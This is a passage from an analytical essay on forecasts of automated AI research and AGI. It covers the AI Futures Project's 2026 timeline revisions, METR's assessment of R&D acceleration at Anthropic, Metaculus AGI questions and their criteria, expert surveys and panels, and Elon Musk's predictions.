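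The authors also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research sooner than the authors themselves did. They argued that if nobody at those companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must count slightly in its favour. This reasoning is sound, but people who expect fast progress are also more likely to take such jobs.

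Their median forecasts for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

### August: forecasting from uplift and revenue

By August the authors had become less satisfied with time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and forecasters disagree about how much the doublings will speed up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of estimating the date.

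The one they preferred uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they track uplift minus 1. Their simplest version has three inputs. Kokotajlo thought that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. After t months:

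uplift = 1 + (2 − 1) × 2^(t/5)

This reaches 20 when 2^(t/5) equals 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The Automated Coder therefore arrives in May 2028. The table shows how changing one input at a time shifts that date.

| Changed input | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.2 now | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 4 now | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
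| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

These alternatives come from the authors' own evidence. METR had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because developers who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part. The average answer in an April Anthropic survey was 4. The authors' full model puts the Automated Coder at an uplift of 32.

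The doubling time is harder to estimate. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, 4. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

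Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. The authors replied that a constant bias would largely not affect the growth rate. But the bias could grow as people become more excited about each new model. METR (2026) objected in its May review of an Anthropic risk report that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

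The second new method uses revenue. A leading AI company's yearly revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The authors extended this curve and guessed what a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

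Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him about the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. They had tried to choose their inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he chose his.

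They also graded AI 2027 again and found that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in February. The two grades are not strictly comparable, because they had dropped some of the older predictions. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which they had missed, and late-2025 predictions about computing power, where they had mostly done well, so the change didn't obviously favour them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

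In the four and a half months before the August forecasts, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about seven months earlier, to November 2027, though the authors described their forecasts as only slightly shorter. He gave an 80% chance of arrival between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so he was far less certain than Kokotajlo of an arrival this decade.

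### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November revision depends mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. Four METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

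METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026.

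METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR also warned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

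Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

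Critics didn't think that was enough. The magazine Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and notes that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. One of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, objects that readers have to guess how much of the report to believe.

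METR's judgement deserves some weight because of its record. It published the 2025 trial in which AI slowed developers down, so it doesn't always find that AI speeds people up, and its researchers had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic. But readers who can see only the index should change their forecasts less than METR's researchers, who saw the rest of the evidence.

### November: back to 2027

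On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, published their new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* under the heading "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster. All the authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, their stand-in for AGI, would arrive before 2028.

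They inferred from METR's report that AI's help had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure. This is a much larger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster researchers don't increase. In August, even the most aggressive of the model's forecasts, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

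The authors then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement of which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Middle of 2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
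| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence. The employees' estimates, the automation figures and the data behind METR's estimate all come from Anthropic. If the company is unusual, or if its figures exaggerate progress, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

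The February date is also weak because the authors kept only the runs that match METR's estimate. This treats 1.7 as an exact measurement, although METR thought the overall acceleration might be only 1.3. Someone who had given a large speed-up a 4% chance would need evidence 24 times more likely under a large speed-up than under a small one to reach 50%. If METR's report was only five times more likely, the probability should rise to 17%. A forecaster may have thought a large speed-up more likely than the model implied, and someone who started at 15% would need a ratio of only about 6 to reach 50%. The authors had other evidence too, but they also concluded that their model had been wrong, without settling why, which makes it a poor guide to what happens next.

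They said AI's effect on progress was now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February they had put a closely related measure, AI's effect on software research, at only 17% of the scenario's pace. Progress may have accelerated in between, but the size of the swing also shows how uncertain these estimates are.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objected that METR's result should not have surprised anyone. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model, had reported a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. He argued that anyone who changed their forecast a lot in November had been wrong beforehand. There was an earlier hint in August, when Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*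 (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2.

Mowshowitz is right about the autumn. The system card gave the authors a reason to start revising their forecast in September, and updating only once a quarter makes gradual news look like a sudden jump. The card isn't evidence that they were careless on 16 August, because Anthropic had not yet published it. Mowshowitz also thinks the new forecast goes somewhat too far, and in a later issue of thezvi he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%.

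### Short tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He thinks benchmarks, which consist of tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, badly overstate what AI can do in ordinary research. OpenAI and Google have published AI's success rates on real tasks inside the companies. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on OpenAI tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and on Google tasks that take about nine minutes. The task lengths estimated from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times longer, and those in the AI 2027 scenario are more than 100 times longer.

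Part of the gap was foreseeable, because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster. A constant gap would also delay the forecast by only about 20 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 4 months each. Naam's evidence about growth is a bigger problem for the forecast. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. If growth stays that slow, the gap will widen and the delay will be longer than 20 months.

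These figures could understate progress, because employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves. They also don't contradict METR's main finding. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and an assistant can be very useful even if it can't work unsupervised for more than 15 minutes. But SAR has to work without human researchers, so the authors' forecast depends on AI moving quickly from assisting people to replacing them. Naam's evidence is relevant to that shift because it is about AI completing tasks by itself.

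OpenAI also published new figures in November. Mother Jones reports that the company found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. METR and the economists could both be right, because METR ruled out only faster growth in computing power for training. If AI were already driving an intelligence explosion, one would expect a similar acceleration at OpenAI, unless Anthropic is well ahead in using AI for research.

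### The change of milestone and of condition

Since AI 2027 came out, the authors have changed the milestone they emphasise twice. In December 2025 they switched to the Automated Coder, which is somewhat easier to reach. In November 2026 they said they would focus mainly on SAR. SAR is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, so the second change can't account for the earlier date.

Readers can compare the Automated Coder dates from January to August and the SAR dates from August to November, but they can't measure the change by comparing a 2025 date for the superhuman coder with a 2026 date for SAR. TED-AI is the best choice for a single series across both years. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, then to about mid-2029 in April 2026. The authors' November range of 35% to 65% is centred on a median at the end of 2027.

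In August the authors announced that they would now assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government action or company decision to slow it down. They admitted that they had been unclear before, since their model's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of them had assumed the opposite. Any of them who had been allowing for a slowdown could therefore have moved to an earlier date in August without learning anything new about AI. They gave no figure for this effect. It should be small, since they say they had given the question little thought, but it makes the April and August dates somewhat harder to compare.

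The condition matters more for scoring. If AI companies or governments halt the training of large models in 2027 and SAR doesn't arrive, nobody can fairly count that as a miss, because the authors stated the condition beforehand. A deliberate slowdown is a real possibility. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one, and according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. In the November post, the authors also urge companies to pause or slow down, which would leave their own forecast unscored.

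A partial slowdown would be harder to judge. Companies often delay models for testing, so one could say they never go as fast as is technically feasible. The November wording makes an exception only for a "substantial" slowdown, which is better, but people could still disagree about what counts. The authors could settle this now by saying how long a pause must last, and at how many companies, to void the forecast.

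They could also publish a forecast without the condition. Suppose an author gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Anyone could score that forecast whether or not the companies slowed down.

### How well the three revisions hold up

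The forecasts are better documented than they were in 2025. In August each author gave the dates by which they thought the Automated Coder had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, so outsiders no longer have to guess the shape of the forecast from a median. When results surprised the authors, they reported how unlikely those results had been under their model.

The authors moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which confirms that they respond to evidence in both directions. It doesn't show that each change was the right size, and a few swings by one forecaster are too little data for the test of excess movement. OpenAI's small increase, unlike METR's report, is evidence for later dates, so the authors should move theirs later if they trust it as much as they trusted METR's figures.

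The April change fits its evidence best. The faster trend explains most of it, and Lifland moved about as far as Kokotajlo without cutting his requirement. The August change was modest, though the agreement between the three methods gave less support than Kokotajlo thought. In November, Lifland moved his median for SAR from around 2030 to 2027 and named METR's report as the biggest reason. An acceleration of that size justifies a large change, but moving the median all the way to 2027 requires more confidence than the public evidence supports that the acceleration is real, that AI caused it, and that it will continue.

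The new forecast is risky because its date is close. Suppose an author gives SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027, a rival gives it 20%, and the year passes without SAR or any slowdown. The evidence then favours the rival by 2 to 1, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now put a third of her trust in the author. The heading makes 2027 sound more certain than the probabilities do, as the title of AI 2027 did, so critics will probably treat a miss as a much bigger failure than those odds justify.

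The authors could test their forecast before December 2027. In October 2026, METR measured a pace about twice the old one, and the authors could predict what it would find if it repeated the study in spring 2027. If SAR is due that year, the pace should by then be well above twice the old one. If it were still twice, or had fallen to 1.5 times, they would have reason to move the date later months before it passed.

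## Metaculus and expert panels: changing forecasts under fixed and changing questions

AI 2027 could switch to a new milestone whenever a better one was found. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events, sets the resolution criteria for each question before forecasting starts. Two of its questions, both from 2020, are the usual source for claims about when "forecasters" expect AGI. The median forecasts on these questions have moved by decades, although the criteria have hardly changed.

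### How Metaculus forms its median

On a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose three people name 2030, 2035 and 2050. The plain median is 2035. If the first person has just updated and counts three times as much as each of the others, the weighted median is 2030. The weighting stops abandoned forecasts from dominating, but it gives extra influence to people who happened to update recently.

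Metaculus's community prediction had a poor early record on AI. A reader's comment under Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, listed its Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A year before the answers were known, the community prediction scored 0.145 on all topics but 0.254 on AI. A second Metaculus forecast, which accounts for each forecaster's track record, scored 0.107 on the same AI questions. These scores are weak evidence for or against the AGI medians because they cover only thirteen AI questions, and answering yes-or-no questions is a different task from forecasting a date.

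### What the two questions require

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* in January 2020. A single system has to meet four requirements, all of them easy for a typical college graduate:

| Requirement | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text and try to tell a program from a person | Disputed |
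| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to | Probably met |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the maths part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met; nobody outside can check the training data |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |

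The system must also be "unified", so that it can explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game. This rules out four separate programs joined together.

In March 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick shared a list by the writer Stefan Schubert that credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), that left only the Atari game. The list overstates GPT-3's performance. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported a score of just under 90% on the original Winograd sentences and 78% on a harder set, so any credit for that test belongs to a later model.

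The limit on SAT exams made sense in 2020 as a guard against memorised answers. But AI companies now train on much of the public internet and seldom say exactly what data they used. A system could answer every question correctly and still fail this requirement, or meet it without anyone being able to confirm that it had.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, called the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge can unmask most commercial chatbots by asking for something they are trained to refuse, such as instructions for a chemical weapon. A chatbot may therefore fail because its developers made it cautious, and they have little reason to build a version that passes.

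The Atari game has a similar problem. Specialised programs got through *Montezuma's Revenge* years ago, but they needed far more than 100 hours of play and couldn't discuss what they were doing. Getting a general system to play it within those limits would take some work and earn a company very little.

The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August and asks for more. Its requirements only have to be achievable by some humans:

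| Requirement | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine | No accepted demonstration |
| Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
| Average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | Met |
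| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a 2021 set of programming tasks, at the first attempt | Hard to tell, because companies have moved on to newer tests |

Metaculus has amended the third requirement. An earlier version, preserved in a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold (*When will the first general AI system be devised*), also required at least 75% in every subject. A stored page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows that this condition was gone by February 2026. There was good reason to drop it, since Aryo Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, so a system that knew the right answers might have scored below 75%.

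The developers of a system can settle either question by credibly stating that it meets the requirements. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts can vote. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus still listed both questions as open.

### The medians since 2020

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the Metaculus forecasts for early 2020 and spring 2023. Most of the later forecasts come from archived copies of Metaculus pages.

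| Date of the reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Middle of 2057 |
| April 2022 | 2036 | – |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
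| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between 2020 and 2022 the first median fell by eighteen years, rose by fifteen and then fell by eleven. The low point in August 2020 came soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, and the drop in April 2022 came just after Google announced its language model PaLM. Forecasters may have been reacting to these systems, but the crowd was also small, with only about 20 members at the start, and its membership was changing.

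The number of people forecasting on the Metaculus question grew from 284 to 354 in the month before the April 2022 reading. If all 70 newcomers had named early dates and nobody else had changed their forecast, the median would have moved to what was previously the 38th percentile date, even without the extra weight for recent forecasts. Metaculus could show how much of a swing comes from newcomers by publishing a second median for people who forecast both before and after the swing.

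In 2025, the Metaculus median date for weakly general AI began to move later. On 31 August 2025 it was 19 April 2027, and by 26 July 2026 it was 23 August 2028, a delay of about 490 days in about 330 days. It looks as though AI disappointed the forecasters.

The passage of time without an arrival can explain most or all of the shift. The August 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before 26 July 2026. Removing that 36% and scaling up the rest would move the median to July 2029. Forecasts usually spread probability more thinly over later dates, which might make the new median earlier, around the end of 2028. Both dates are later than the median the forecasters gave.

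This calculation probably overstates the effect, because the question can resolve to a date in the past. If judges decide next year that an existing system qualifies, the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described that system and its abilities. In October 2026 the forecast still gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026. Some of that may come from forecasters who hadn't updated, and some from forecasters who thought an already announced system would count. If forecasters in July 2026 kept half of the 36% for the latter reason, waiting would explain about 400 of the 490 days, leaving about 90 that could reflect a more pessimistic view of AI progress.

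The question's detailed requirements may also have kept pushing the date back. From October 2025 to July 2026, the median forecast stayed almost exactly two years away, which is what a constant chance of about 29% a year would produce. A constant chance makes sense if the forecast depends mostly on when someone will test a chatbot on an old Atari game, because better AI makes success more likely once someone tries but doesn't give anyone a reason to try.

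In 2025, the second question's median moved from April 2030 to June 2033 in about eight months. The February forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026, so perhaps 10% of the probability fell within those eight months. Removing that 10% once those months had passed would have moved the median to around the end of 2031, about half of the actual shift. The rest probably reflects a change in forecasters' opinions or in who was forecasting. The amendment to the MMLU requirement made the question easier, so it can't explain a later date. Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their own forecasts later in the same period.

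The medians then moved earlier between late July and late October 2026, by almost a year for weakly general AI and about two years for the first general AI system. The passage of time can't have caused this shift, and neither can METR's report on Anthropic, which appeared in November. But it coincided with a series of strong results in mathematics, including OpenAI's claim in September to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions.

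### Whether forecasters answer the question as written

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and scores forecasters by the written criteria. But many people read the medians as forecasts of AGI in the everyday sense, and some forecasters may too. In March 2023, a commenter under Leong's post asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft researchers had just reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Another replied that the question was only about its four requirements.

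One critic argued in 2024 that the median dates were too early for anyone who had read the question's criteria. To the critic, a date three years away seemed rash if every system has seen more than ten SAT exams and every chatbot reveals that it is a machine by refusing requests. Someone replied that early dates could be reasonable for a set of such short tasks, and that it was unclear whether forecasters were answering the written criteria or their own idea of AGI.

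The medians suggest that some forecasters may have taken the question's text literally. In October 2026 the median forecast on a separate Metaculus question was a gap of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding this to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Superintelligence could hardly come first if "general AI" had its everyday meaning, but it could under the question's text, because a superintelligent program might appear before anyone had it build the required model Ferrari. This evidence is only suggestive, because medians don't add up exactly and the question about the gap had 357 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the general AI question.

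The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* took its name from the Metaculus question, but its creator planned to resolve it by whether he and most industry experts agreed that weak AGI existed, rather than by detailed criteria. When users asked what would happen if nobody had run the Turing test, or if the experts were satisfied but the Atari game remained unsolved, he could only promise to use common sense. He also said that he expected the technology to qualify but was betting on No because he doubted that the experts would admit it.

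Metaculus could learn more by asking a separate question about each requirement. If forecasters gave the Winograd requirement a 99% chance of being met by the end of 2027, the SAT requirement 60% and the Atari requirement 50%, the chance that a single system met all of them by then could not exceed 50%. A combined forecast of 70% would show that people weren't answering the question as written.

### When a fixed test goes out of date

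Keeping the criteria fixed prevents anyone from moving the goalposts, but a test whose wording never changes can stop measuring what people wanted to know. The weakly general AI question, written in 2020, lists tasks that its author hoped would go together with general ability. AI systems have since learned to write software and prove theorems, but no one has settled whether they meet the question's Atari game requirement.

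An outdated test can mislead in both directions. A system might pass all four parts and still be unable to do an office job, because each part is short and a job requires keeping track of work over weeks. Another system might be able to do most office jobs but fail the test because it refuses to discuss chemical weapons. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the harder Metaculus question won't deserve to be called AGI, but there were only seven traders, so the figure is weak evidence.

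A sceptic who says a test is outdated may be right, even if the complaint is convenient, but the complaint is more convincing when made before a system passes the test. In online discussions in 2022 and 2023, some people pointed out that the four requirements fell well short of automating human work. They were not excusing a failed prediction, since no system had met the requirements.

The honest remedy is to open a new question and leave the old one running, which is roughly what Metaculus did. Its first question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, with a note that the bar was arguably somewhat low. Metaculus opened a harder question seven months later, and has renamed the first to refer to "weakly general AI". The new name describes the requirements better, and forecasts already made still count.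 But someone who finds an old screenshot with "AGI" in the title may think that Metaculus once predicted AGI for January 2026, although its forecasters had predicted a program that could pass four tests.

A user who had written about AGI forecasts later opened another question about only the Turing test. The question requires a conversation of at least two hours, and both the judges and the people competing with the AI must be experts in how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human competitors. These rules leave much less room for dispute than the phrase "reliably pass".

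Changing a live question, as Metaculus did with MMLU, is riskier. The graph continues as a single line, although the forecasts before and after the change are for different questions. The effect was probably small here, because the robot and the Turing test are likely to take longer than the exam questions. For a larger change, the same people would need to forecast both versions for a period. If they gave 2028 for the old text and 2033 for the new one in the same week, readers would know that five years of any later difference came from the wording.

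Metaculus must also resolve the old question. It can declare a question ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if one of its assumptions no longer holds, and in both cases nobody gets a score. The SAT requirement might one day justify declaring this question ambiguous. Loss of relevance would not justify either step, since a forecaster who said in 2020 that no single system would pass these four tests before 2030 made a clear prediction and deserves a score for it.

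### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question assumes that science continues without a major disruption. Respondents gave it a 50% chance of existing by about 2060 in the 2022 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the December 2024 survey.

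Each survey reached a different group. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences, the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six conferences and journals, and the one after that had somewhat more than 1,000. Only about one in six of the researchers invited in 2022 and 2023 replied, and people with strong views about AGI may be more willing to answer. Part of the thirteen-year change between those two surveys could therefore come from differences in who answered. But the growth of chatbots in the same year is an obvious reason for researchers to have changed their minds, and Metaculus forecasts moved in the same direction.

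The wording of the question affected forecasts much more than the year of the survey. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each job better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that outdo people at every task. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents also gave earlier dates when they chose the year for a given probability than when they chose the probability for a given year. Because answers depend this much on phrasing, a five-year shift between surveys is hard to interpret unless the phrasing stays identical, which AI Impacts has been careful to ensure for its main questions.

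Forecasting tournaments give people more reason to think before they answer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, held one that included superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* reports a median of 2060 for "advanced AI" among the superforecasters and 2046 among the experts. The organisers could not wait until 2060 to award prizes, so they rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers, which encourages effort but also guessing what a group believes.

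### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The institute now runs a standing panel called LEAP, which repeatedly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported median AGI forecasts of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition is demanding because AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

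These medians cover only futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. The typical panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI existed. The experts' median of 2050 therefore implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by that year (half of 80%), and a median over all possible futures would be later.

The headline expert dates for AGI moved from 2042 at the end of 2024 to 2050 in the spring of 2026, but they can't show whether anyone changed their mind. AI Impacts and the institute asked different people about different milestones, and AI Impacts did not make its forecasts conditional on AGI arriving this century. The same is true of the roughly seventeen-year gap between the LEAP experts and the general AI question on Metaculus in June 2026, since a system could build the Ferrari and pass the exams without outperforming the best lawyers and accountants.

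Panel members have also made forecasts for the near future, and these can be scored. Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI and belongs to the panel, compared many of them with the results. As Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports, most were too low:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists | 94% by September 2026 |
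| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI Impacts' respondents did no better on mathematics. In December 2024, their median date for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium problems was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have done this 28 years before that date, although mathematicians may need several years to confirm the proof. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

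He blames his errors on two mistakes that other forecasters probably shared. He doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a steady number of points. On many tests, scores tend to double early on, so a system that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to reach 8% next than 6%.

Todd has a stake in the answer, because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But the institute reached a similar conclusion about its own panel, saying in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The pattern has exceptions. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey overestimated 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified, and most LEAP panellists correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

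How far these results should move a forecast for AGI depends on how closely the tests track progress towards it. A panellist who thinks AGI mostly requires better mathematics and programming should move her date a lot earlier. One who thinks the hard part is learning a job over months, or dealing with clients, can accept every result in the table and barely change his date. He should then name a test of that ability and the score he expects in a year or two.

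LEAP is well placed to find out which of them is right, because it can ask the same people the same question again. Its AGI medians come from answers given in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics. If the panel's experts still say 2050 in the next round, the institute could ask those whose FrontierMath forecasts were far off what result would have changed their minds.

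## Dates given by company heads: Musk, Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike members of the LEAP panel, who answer questions that somebody else wrote, the heads of AI companies choose their own definitions and deadlines. They usually give their forecasts in interviews, essays or social media posts, and they reach a far larger audience than the panel does. They also see AI systems before the public does, so their forecasts may contain information that outsiders lack. But they rarely publish probabilities or criteria, so readers can score the forecasts only by their exact wording.

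### Musk and the end of next year

In 2023 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, predicted AGI by 2029, according to Cheddar. On 8 April 2024 he gave a much earlier date in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes him as expecting AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that in the same interview he took AGI to mean AI smarter than the smartest human and said it was "probably next year, within two years". The prediction depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up, according to the Irish Times (2024).

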